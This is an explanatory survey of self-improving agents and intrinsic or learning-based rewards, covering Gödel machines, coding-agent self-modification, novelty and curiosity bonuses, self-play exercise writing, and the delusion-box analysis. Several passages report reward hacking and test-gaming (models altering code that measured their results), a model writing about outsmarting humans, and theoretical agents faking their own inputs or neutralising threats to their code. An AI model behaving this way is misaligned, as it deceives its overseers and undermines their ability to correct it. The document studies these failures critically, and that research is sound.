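A *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that

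utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and searching on

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. For example, the machine might prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, because the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime.

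Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. The option to keep searching already includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so if waiting were better, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it. The utility of a switch also includes its effects on all later rewrites, so one proof covers improvements to the task-solving code, to the code that improves it, and so on.

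The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that someone has supplied a utility function in formal language. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some improvements cannot be proved, and a real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

The theorem also gives learning no special status. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial program spends a long time preparing, but pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. According to *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, an optimal rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. The machine would give up its ability to improve whenever doing so raised its utility.

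### Judging agents by their descendants

Useful proofs are hard to find, so recent systems test their modifications instead. They work with *coding agents*, which combine a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. The agent can edit this software, including its prompts and tools, but the language model stays the same.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system repeatedly picks an agent, has it modify itself, and scores the new agent on programming problems. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that another system, SICA, has the best-scoring agent make the next improvement. Both systems rely on the assumption that an agent that programs well is also good at improving agents, because improving an agent is a programming task.

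Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, challenged this assumption with a system they had first presented in 2025. They judge an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade metaproductivity = expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends

The system can't know this in advance, so it uses the share of tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose two agents and their descendants have taken ten tests each:

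| Agent | Own result | First descendant | Second descendant | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

A has the higher score, but B has the better clade, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few tests a chance of being chosen.

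Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, knowing the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The conditions are that only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each modification uses one unit of it. The real system has only an estimate of clade metaproductivity, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

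To test the estimate, the team looked up the best score each agent's descendants had reached by the end of a run and calculated how closely it correlated with the measure each system used to choose parents. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For the clade measure, they left out the agent itself and the branch with the best descendant, because otherwise the measure would have contained part of the answer. SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot are collections of programming problems.

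| System | Measure | SWE-bench Verified (60 problems) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's results | 0.778 | 0.626 |

An agent's own score thus accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, while the clade's results account for 39% to 61%. However, these correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights, the clade measure's lead over SICA on SWE-bench Verified is smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444. Each system also produced its own family tree of agents, so the measures ranked different agents.

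All three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench problems. SICA's best agent solved 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 34. A lead of two problems is small, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA ran into repeated errors before using its full budget.

Wang and colleagues then ran a longer search on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested the resulting agent on 207 other problems. Based on the percentages they report, it solved 83, compared with 72 for the initial agent and 82 for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model. The improvement carried over to new problems, but these were also programming problems, and the test did not measure whether the final agent was better at improving agents.

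*Darwin Gödel Machine* uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to generate instructions for each modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure editable too, and extends the method beyond programming. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives early feedback on each problem and evolves along with the coding agent. The full benchmark is still run after the review.

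Other studies found less benefit from letting agents design agents. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) concludes that the gains rarely justify the cost of designing and running the new agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents that had to build other agents rarely matched human designs. None fully surpassed the human baseline on SWE-bench or GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

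### The regress

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade's scores instead of its own, but these are still scores on programming problems. Designers can recognise a better learner only by testing what it has learned. In the earlier example, Learner C's 20-point improvement depends on four test scores, one before and one after each course. Measuring whether the improvement was speeding up would take a third course and two more scores, and any further level of measurement would also depend on test scores.

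The Gödel machine solves only half of this problem. It can improve its own method of improvement, so it needs no other loop above it, but someone still has to supply its utility function.

Letting the outer loop also set the inner loop's reward does not help because, as Gershman notes, a system free to define its own reward could give every output the maximum. Designers of learned rewards therefore usually score the outer loop on task performance.

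The regress does not show that the inner score has to be a task reward. The score could be prediction error, or the length of the shortest description the learner finds for its data. The outer loop would then favour learners that reduce the error or the length quickly, and designers would choose the data and the measure instead of a list of tasks. The regress does rule out an objective that refers only to learning ability, without specifying what the agent should learn.

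### An agent that chooses its own goals

Gershman's proposal, a *subjective function*, lets the agent decide what counts as success. The agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches it. The goal's *value* is the reward the agent can expect on average, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent has its own estimate of this value. Gershman wants the agent to maximise its total surprise, counting good surprises as positive and bad ones as negative. The intermediate steps cancel, which leaves

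expected surprise = true value − the agent's own estimate

Suppose an agent gives itself a 30% chance of getting through a maze. Halfway through, it raises the estimate to 60%, and then it finds the exit. Its surprises are 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the reward of 1 minus the original estimate of 0.3. The same formula guides the choice between goals:

| Goal | True chance of success | Agent's estimate | Expected surprise |
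|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has often solved | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new maze | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A maze that looks easier than it is | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The agent picks the new maze. Once its estimate has risen to match its true chance of success, the maze no longer surprises it, and it moves on.

Gershman anticipates the objection that a rule for choosing objectives is just another objective. He answers that his rule depends on the agent rather than on an external task. This changes who chooses the task, but the agent still needs an internal score, because the true value in the formula is its success at the chosen goal. Designers also still decide which goals are possible and what counts as reaching one. The formula doesn't reward learning ability either, because a slow learner could keep earning surprise as long as it found new mazes.

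The formula can even discourage learning. In the last row of the table, the agent does best by avoiding the maze, because trying it would correct an overly favorable estimate. Gershman compares this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

This formula is also hard to use in practice. To choose a goal with it, the agent must know how far its estimate is from the truth, but if it knew that, it could correct the estimate. Gershman's derivation assumes the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly. He also acknowledges that the agent may not know the best policy for a new goal, and suggests using a substitute to judge the goal, such as the agent's policy for its current goal. He says the proposal is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

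### An agent that curates its knowledge

Zhou and colleagues propose to reward an agent for keeping its knowledge adaptable. Their agent stores what it knows in a library of small programs. A *curator* decides what to keep, and an *executor* uses the library on the next task. The curator's reward is *representational empowerment*, which applies the idea of empowerment to the agent's own knowledge:

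representational empowerment = variety of the libraries it could turn this one into − uncertainty about the result of each change

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns melodies. The first library has one program that raises the pitch and one that lowers it. They estimate that small changes could turn it into about 6 usefully different libraries, which gives log₂(6), or 2.59 bits. The second library has one program that moves the pitch in either direction and one that repeats a pattern. They estimate 18 variants, or 4.17 bits. The third contains a neural network that can produce a huge range of melodies. They estimate 21 variants, or 4.39 bits, but many changes to this library have unpredictable effects. Subtracting 0.75 bits for this leaves 3.64, so the curator prefers the second library.

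The formula contains no test score, so this proposal comes closer than Gershman's to avoiding the regress. But it still depends on tasks. The curator considers a new program only after it has proved useful on a task. Someone also has to decide when two libraries are usefully different, and one option Zhou and colleagues suggest is to learn a task-relevant measure of similarity.

The numbers in the example are also rough. The count of 18 includes variations in how the pitch moves, but the count of 6 includes only variations in style, rhythm or articulation. Zhou and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and report no experiment. To find out whether the 4.17-bit library prepares an agent better than the 2.59-bit one, they would have to give new melodies to an agent with each library and score the results.

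## When does rewarding learning work better than rewarding the task?

Even if designers can recognise a better learner only by testing it on tasks, the task score is not always the best thing to train it on. Agents sometimes do better on a task when something else guides them, mainly when the score gives too little guidance or the agent cannot plan far enough ahead. This evidence bears on the training claim but not on the final-goal claim, because researchers still judged success by tests that people had chosen.

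### How task reward fails

An agent learns nothing from a task reward until it earns some. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of traps, and rewards are so rare, or *sparse*, that even perfect play can take hundreds of steps to get from one to the next. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

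A *deceptive* reward gives plenty of guidance but leads the agent the wrong way. The first level of the same game has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must open two doors at the end, and so must leave two easier doors closed. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, so an agent that follows the points runs out of keys before it can open the last two.

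Agents can also hack the score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. More capable systems have more ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some leading models cheated on programming tasks, for example by altering the code that measured their results. However, agents can hack rewards for learning too, so this third failure is a reason to prefer those rewards only where they are harder to hack than task rewards.

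### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deceptive rewards with simulated robots in mazes. A neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary program improved the networks. In the ordinary version, the program kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal, made slightly altered copies of them, and repeated the process. In *novelty search*, it instead kept the networks whose robots finished in unusual places:

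novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots

Suppose a maze has a dead end one metre from the goal, separated from it by a wall, and dozens of robots have already finished there. The next robot to finish there scores high for closeness to the goal but near zero for novelty. Another robot takes the first bend of the real route and finishes ten metres from the goal, four metres from the nearest place an earlier robot stopped. A search that rewards closeness to the goal discards this robot, while novelty search keeps it and builds on it.

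In the harder maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while searching directly for the goal succeeded in only 3 of 40. Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged walker. Lehman and Stanley concluded that methods that ignore the objective are the best way to solve some problems.

The objective still played a part in the experiment, because the researchers counted a run as a success only if a robot reached the goal. They also measured novelty by final position. The goal was a position inside a walled maze, so a search that spread robots across the maze was likely to reach it eventually. If they had measured novelty by the robots' average speed, for example, there would be little reason to expect the same result. Novelty also differs from learning, because a robot can finish somewhere new without having learned anything.

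In *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* (2009), Risi, Stanley and colleagues applied the same idea to networks that learn during their lifetime. They argue that a task score can select against the ability to learn. At first, a network can usually improve its score more easily with a fixed behavior than with a half-developed ability to learn. In the ten-button boxes from the previous section, a learner that tries every button in turn but forgets the results gets 2 points, no more than one that always presses the same button. Searching helps only if the learner also remembers what it finds, so selection for points does nothing to preserve searching until memory has developed.

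Later researchers mostly brought the objective back in some form. *Quality diversity* methods look for a wide range of behaviours and the best example of each. Other researchers solved deceptive problems without rewarding novelty, by splitting the objective into several parts and selecting for each.

### Exploring when rewards are rare

Burda and colleagues built a reward for unfamiliar experiences into an agent that played Atari games. Their method, *random network distillation*, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen of the game into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent has seen:

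bonus = squared difference between the two networks' outputs

The second network predicts well on familiar screens and badly on new ones, so the agent gets a large bonus for reaching a new room. The first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so unpredictable events do not by themselves produce errors, and the bonus is less vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem than one based on ordinary prediction error.

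The agent received both game points and the bonus, but the researchers treated them differently when a game ended. Bonuses in later games still counted as consequences of the agent's earlier actions. Otherwise the agent would have had too much reason to avoid a risky jump that might lead to a secret room. The researchers counted game points only within the current game, because an agent that could carry them over might have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again.

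The table gives average final scores in six games where rewards are hard to find. The second column of scores shows results with a bonus based on errors in predicting what happens next.

| Game | Game points only | With prediction-error bonus | With random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
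| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation more than tripled the score. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the average human on that game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The method made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! no method found any points. The prediction-error bonus did worse than no bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent standing between two rooms could not predict which one it would be in next, and it kept going back and forth.

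The team also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for game points. One agent found 21 of the level's 24 rooms, and four of the five runs with the same settings reached a best score of 6,700. Curiosity led to high scores here because the agents had to pick up keys and open doors to see new rooms, and the game gives points for doing so. Their scores did not stay high, because they had no reason to repeat an action once it had become familiar.

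Even with both rewards, curiosity eventually interfered with the task. Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, which the researchers called "dancing with skulls". They suspect that dangerous moments stayed interesting because the agent rarely experienced them. The agent also rarely saved the keys for the last two doors, because the curiosity bonus for doing so was too small to make up for the points it would have to give up.

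DeepMind's Agent57, which also used rewards for novelty, outscored the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection in 2020. Researchers are still working on the side effects of these rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that random network distillation can change which policy is best, and mentions a method called EIPO that adjusts the weight of the novelty bonus automatically. Researchers in this area also measure success by the game score.

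### Giving a limited agent a different goal

A perfect planner has no use for such a bonus. It already finds the behaviour that earns the most task reward, so a different reward can at best lead it to behave just as well. Real agents have limited computation and experience, and for them the best reward to train on may differ from the reward that the designer cares about. The *optimal reward framework* of Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a search problem:

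best reward = the reward that leads the agent to earn the most of the designer's reward

The idea comes from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal that seeks food and play may leave more offspring than one that tries to work out how to reproduce.

Suppose a robot starts in the first of six rooms in a row and has 20 steps. At each step it stays or moves to a neighbouring room, then earns the points for the room it is in. The first room is worth 1 point, the last is worth 10, and the others are worth nothing. The robot can plan only two steps ahead. Staying for both steps earns 2 points, more than any plan that leaves the room, so the robot never leaves and earns 20 points in total.

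Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 points for each room the robot enters for the first time. Two new rooms are worth 4 points, so the robot moves on. It reaches the last room on the fifth step and stays there until the end, which earns 160 points, not counting the bonus.

This success depends on the robot's limits and on what is in the building. A robot that could plan five steps ahead would head for the last room without a bonus. If the last room were worth nothing, the robot with the bonus could get stuck there, because the first room would be too far away to include in a two-step plan. It might then earn 0 points instead of 20, and the bonus would raise the average score only if more than one building in eight had the 10-point room.

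In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis state the general conclusion that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues' *Strong Mitigation* uses the term *weak mitigation* to mean that a reward exists with which a limited agent does better. This doesn't establish that the benefit is worth what it takes to find the reward. In the example, the designer could find it by hand, but only by knowing how far the robot plans and what the rooms usually contain.

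Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used meta-learning to find the reward. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The program picks a task and creates an agent with a random policy.
2. The agent goes through a *lifetime* of many attempts at the task. A recurrent network reads the history of the whole lifetime and produces an intrinsic reward at each step. The agent learns only from this reward.
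3. During the lifetime, the program repeatedly adjusts the recurrent network to increase the total task reward over the whole lifetime.
4. The program picks another task and creates a new agent, but keeps the recurrent network.

The agents were tested in small grid worlds. In the first, the task was to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight back there on later attempts. Two standard curiosity rewards also encouraged exploration, but continued to do so after the agent had found the goal. The outer loop learned to reward exploration without being programmed to, because exploring helped the agent until it found the goal and was no longer useful afterward.

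In the second world, the agent could visit three objects. In each lifetime, object A was worth a random amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C, return to the better one, and avoid B throughout. Zheng and colleagues then turned the objects into boxes and added a key that the agent needed to open them. Agents that learned from task reward alone did not learn to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally.

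In the last world, A and C swapped values every 250 attempts. The learned reward turned negative a few attempts before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its current choice and quicker to change. A general reward for novelty could not have prepared the agent for the swap, because it contains no information about how this world works.

The comparison gives the learned reward an advantage, because it carried over knowledge from many earlier lifetimes while the alternatives started from scratch. The *RL²* network from the previous section also carries over knowledge, and it did better than the learned reward because it starts each lifetime with a useful policy instead of a random one. The learned reward did better when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, because it still rewarded going to the correct places, while *RL²* had learned movements that now led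 the wrong way. The researchers judged all these rewards by how much task reward the agents earned.

### When a means becomes the goal

Rewarding a useful step on the way to a goal can also be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that moves between waiting, preparation and goal states. The agent gets nothing for waiting, loses 1 point for each step in preparation, and gets a large reward at the goal. It has to pass through preparation to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to waiting.

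Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for preparation because it leads to the goal. Under this mistaken reward, the full cycle earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in preparation earns 5 per step, so the agent prepares forever and never reaches the goal. By the designer's true reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, even 1 point for preparation would cause this failure.

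The general version of this result is a theorem about mixing a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward that the state leads to:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The agent gets stuck in preparation, however small β is, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely return to the rewarding states but can easily return to a useful step on the way. They cite a case in which another research team trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. The reward was high near the top of a ladder that the agent had to cross to get the key, and the agent stayed at the top.

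Learning is often a form of preparation, so the theorem appears to contradict the optimal reward framework, but the two results assume different kinds of agent. Singh and colleagues consider an agent that cannot find the best behaviour, and their reward makes up for this weakness. Marklund's agent always finds the behaviour that earns the most, so it has no such weakness, and any error in the reward affects what it does. A bonus that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one. In the example with six rooms, suppose the last room is worth nothing and the robot can plan all 20 steps ahead. Without the bonus, it stays in the first room and earns 20 points. With the bonus, the designer gets only 15 points, because the robot spends the last five steps entering the five new rooms. Each of those steps earns the robot 2 points of bonus and loses it only 1 point.

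The optimal reward framework also has the designer test candidate rewards and keep the one that does best on the true objective. Nobody makes this check in Marklund's example. Because the true objective is itself one of the candidates, a perfect search could never choose anything worse. But the check covers only the agents and tasks in the search. A reward chosen for a short-sighted agent can become harmful after the agent improves, unless the designer searches again.

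It also matters whether the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. The bonus for new rooms runs out after five rooms, whereas the mistaken reward for preparation never does. Designers can avoid endless loops by giving each situation a number for how promising it is and rewarding only changes in that number, so that an agent going round in a circle loses as much as it gains. Such bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged if designers also account correctly for delay. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle without this protection, which earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely.

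Lidayan, Dennis and Russell apply this theory to the agent's knowledge as well as its surroundings, and use it to identify conditions that limit the harm from intrinsic rewards. A reward for learning progress is close to the safe form, because the agent can earn only a limited total from any one subject. This reward could still cause Marklund's failure if the agent never ran out of new things to learn, because it could then keep preparing forever.

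### Language models that write their own exercises

Language models can learn from programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, but people usually have to collect the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. The same model acts as *proposer* and *solver*. Each exercise concerns a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input:

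1. The proposer sees a few earlier exercises and writes a program with an input that should differ from them.
2. A computer runs the program twice and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain forbidden modules, or give different outputs on the two runs.
3. The solver has to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
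4. The computer checks the answer, and the solver earns 1 point if it is right.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The program estimates this from eight attempts:

reward = 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds; otherwise 1 − success rate

| Correct answers in eight attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
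| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for exercises of moderate difficulty, but the highest reward goes to exercises the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. They also say the reward reflects how much the model will improve by practising, but the program never measures that improvement. It uses difficulty as a substitute, on the assumption that a model learns most from exercises it can solve only occasionally.

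Training began with one trivial example program, although the language model had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code. The researchers then tested several models on standard programming and mathematics problems written by people. Each score below is the average of a model's programming and mathematics scores. Labels such as 7B give a model's size in billions of adjustable weights, and "Coder" marks models with extra training on code.

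| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the 7B Coder model's improvement came in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people.

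That comparison mixes different starting models. The best rival started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems, while *Absolute Zero* reached 46.8 from the same model. Problems selected by people also worked better for Llama, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. *Absolute Zero* did better from the Coder model, where two rivals trained on 22,000 coding problems reached 42.4 and 44.3. On these figures, self-written exercises can work about as well as human-selected ones, but they are not consistently better.

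A further experiment tested how much the proposer's reward contributes. The researchers trained the ordinary 7B model only as a solver and let it propose exercises without rewarding it for proposing good ones. It reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Practice with automatic checking therefore accounted for 5.6 of the 7 points of improvement, and the reward for learnability added the other 1.4. Zhao and colleagues say that training the proposer may not be the most important part of the method for now.

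They also report what they call an "uh-oh moment". While reasoning about an exercise, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw several worrying passages like this and concluded that such systems still need human oversight. The passage justifies a closer look, but it is weak evidence that the model had acquired such a goal. It also does not show that the reward for learnability caused the text, since Llama might have produced something similar after other training.

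Several later systems changed what the proposer is rewarded for or where its exercises come from. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes some of them. R-Zero rewards mathematics questions that the solver is uncertain about and penalises repetition. Agent0 adds tool use and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, which removes the need for an outside check but can reinforce a mistake shared across the solver's answers. R-Few reintroduces human material through solved examples, and SPICE does so through documents. *Learning What to Practice* records the causes of the solver's repeated errors and uses them to write new questions. Self-written exercises can also degenerate, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that continued improvement depends on exercises that still contain something to learn.

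These systems start from models that have already learned from human data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started two models from random weights. One wrote programs for a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. Neither saw natural data during training. When the researchers tested the second model on several natural datasets, its prediction error fell predictably as they used more computation for training. They still needed outside data to find out whether the models had learned anything useful.

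## Would a knowledge-seeking agent fake its own observations?

The strongest formal argument that learning rewards are harder to hack than task rewards is about agents that can tamper with their own senses. A robot that earns points when its camera shows a clean floor could tape a photo of a clean floor over the lens, but this wouldn't help a robot that wants to find out what is on the floor, because it would learn nothing from the photo.

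### An agent that considers every computable world

The argument uses idealised agents modelled on *AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assumes that some computer program generates everything it observes. Each candidate program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations, and shorter programs start out more likely:

initial weight of a program = 2^−(its length in bits)

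A 10-bit program therefore gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. In the simplest version, where no program involves chance, the agent discards every program that would have produced different observations from the ones it received. It then plans ahead by averaging over the programs that are left:

value of an action = average over possible observations of (utility of the result + value of the best next action)

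AIXI's utility is the reward that arrives with each observation. Related agents plan the same way but have other utility functions. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) stresses that these agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists study it to learn what a goal would lead an agent to do if its computation were unlimited.

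### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such agents a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At each step, the agent sends an action to the outside world and a program to the box, and the program determines what the agent sees. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe it does. The box represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

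They compared four agents:

| Agent | Utility | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once, when the observations show that it has reached its goal | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Something easy to predict |
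| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total initial weight of the programs that still fit its observations | Nothing, most of the time |

For the reward-seeker, let *P* be the probability it gives to having a box, and *r* the average reward it gets without using one. If the box exists, using it earns 1 per step, and if it doesn't, the attempt earns at least 0. An agent that leaves the box alone earns *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. So

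value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P)

The agent will use the box once *P* is greater than P × r + 1 − P, which simplifies to

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, when the average reward is 0.5. It rises to about 0.91 when the average reward is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the agent may start using it below these thresholds.

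The goal-seeker can need much less evidence before it uses the box, because each step of delay halves the utility of reaching its goal. Suppose it could reach its goal in ten steps of real work, or have the box fake success in three. It then uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box works is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeker learns from mistakes, and each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose all the programs that include a box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true program has a weight of about one in a million. The agent then needs roughly three mistakes to conclude that it has a box and 20 to identify the world it is in. Once it discovers the box, it can avoid the remaining mistakes by having the box print zeros forever.

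Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that it can still think clearly and see the world, since it replaces only the reward. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau also point out that self-improvement, as in a Gödel machine, would not stop the agent from using the box.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

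The knowledge-seeker gains utility by ruling out programs. Suppose eight equally weighted programs are left. All of them include a box, and they differ in three yes-or-no facts about the world. If we scale their total weight to 1, the agent's utility is −1. A real observation that settles one fact leaves four programs and raises the utility to −1/2, and settling all three facts raises it to −1/8. If the agent instead has the box print zeros, all eight programs predict zeros, so none is ruled out and the utility stays at −1 however long the agent watches.

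In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau gives the intuition that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he is "not 100% sure". He also warns against confusing knowledge-seeking with wanting to predict the future. An agent that wanted to predict the future might jump into a trap where nothing ever changes, since its predictions there would be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent sees no value in the trap or in a box full of zeros, because it would learn nothing new from either.

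### How much the argument establishes

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems with proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the arguments about the first three agents as formal in style but incomplete as proofs.

The statement about knowledge-seeking also applies only to an agent that already knows which program runs its world but still scores its observations by what they would teach someone who doesn't. It is like a teacher who knows the answer and picks the experiments that will teach a student the most. Ring and Orseau expect a real learner to end up behaving like this agent, but they do not prove it.

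The statement is only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still use the box sometimes. The agent would have to try the box at least once to find out that it exists. It would also lose nothing by running a program that swaps every 0 and 1, because it could swap them back. The argument applies to programs that hide the world from the agent.

The box also has to be unable to produce randomness, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists among the conditions under which a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world. If the agent could connect the box to a source of fair coin tosses, each toss would halve the weight of the histories that fit, as the informative observation did in the example. The agent could keep tossing the coin indefinitely, even after the three facts had run out.

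Even if the argument succeeds, protections other than knowledge-seeking are possible. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that wanted a clean floor would then check whether the floor in its model was clean. It would gain nothing by putting the photo over the lens, provided that its model included the photo. Designers could keep a task as the goal, but the agent's model would have to be right about the floor and the camera.

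### When the environment can destroy the agent

An agent that cannot be harmed risks nothing by deluding itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau therefore placed the agent's code inside the environment, which could read and change it. They added a fifth agent for comparison, a survival agent that gets 1 point for every step on which its original code is intact.

With a delusion box, the reward-seeker behaves just like the survival agent. The box can give it a reward of 1 at every step, so the only thing it can lose is the code that keeps the box switched on. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the only possible change to its code turns the agent into a "simpleton" that sets the box to zero. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeker needs to watch for danger, but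 whatever it sees may contradict its predictions.

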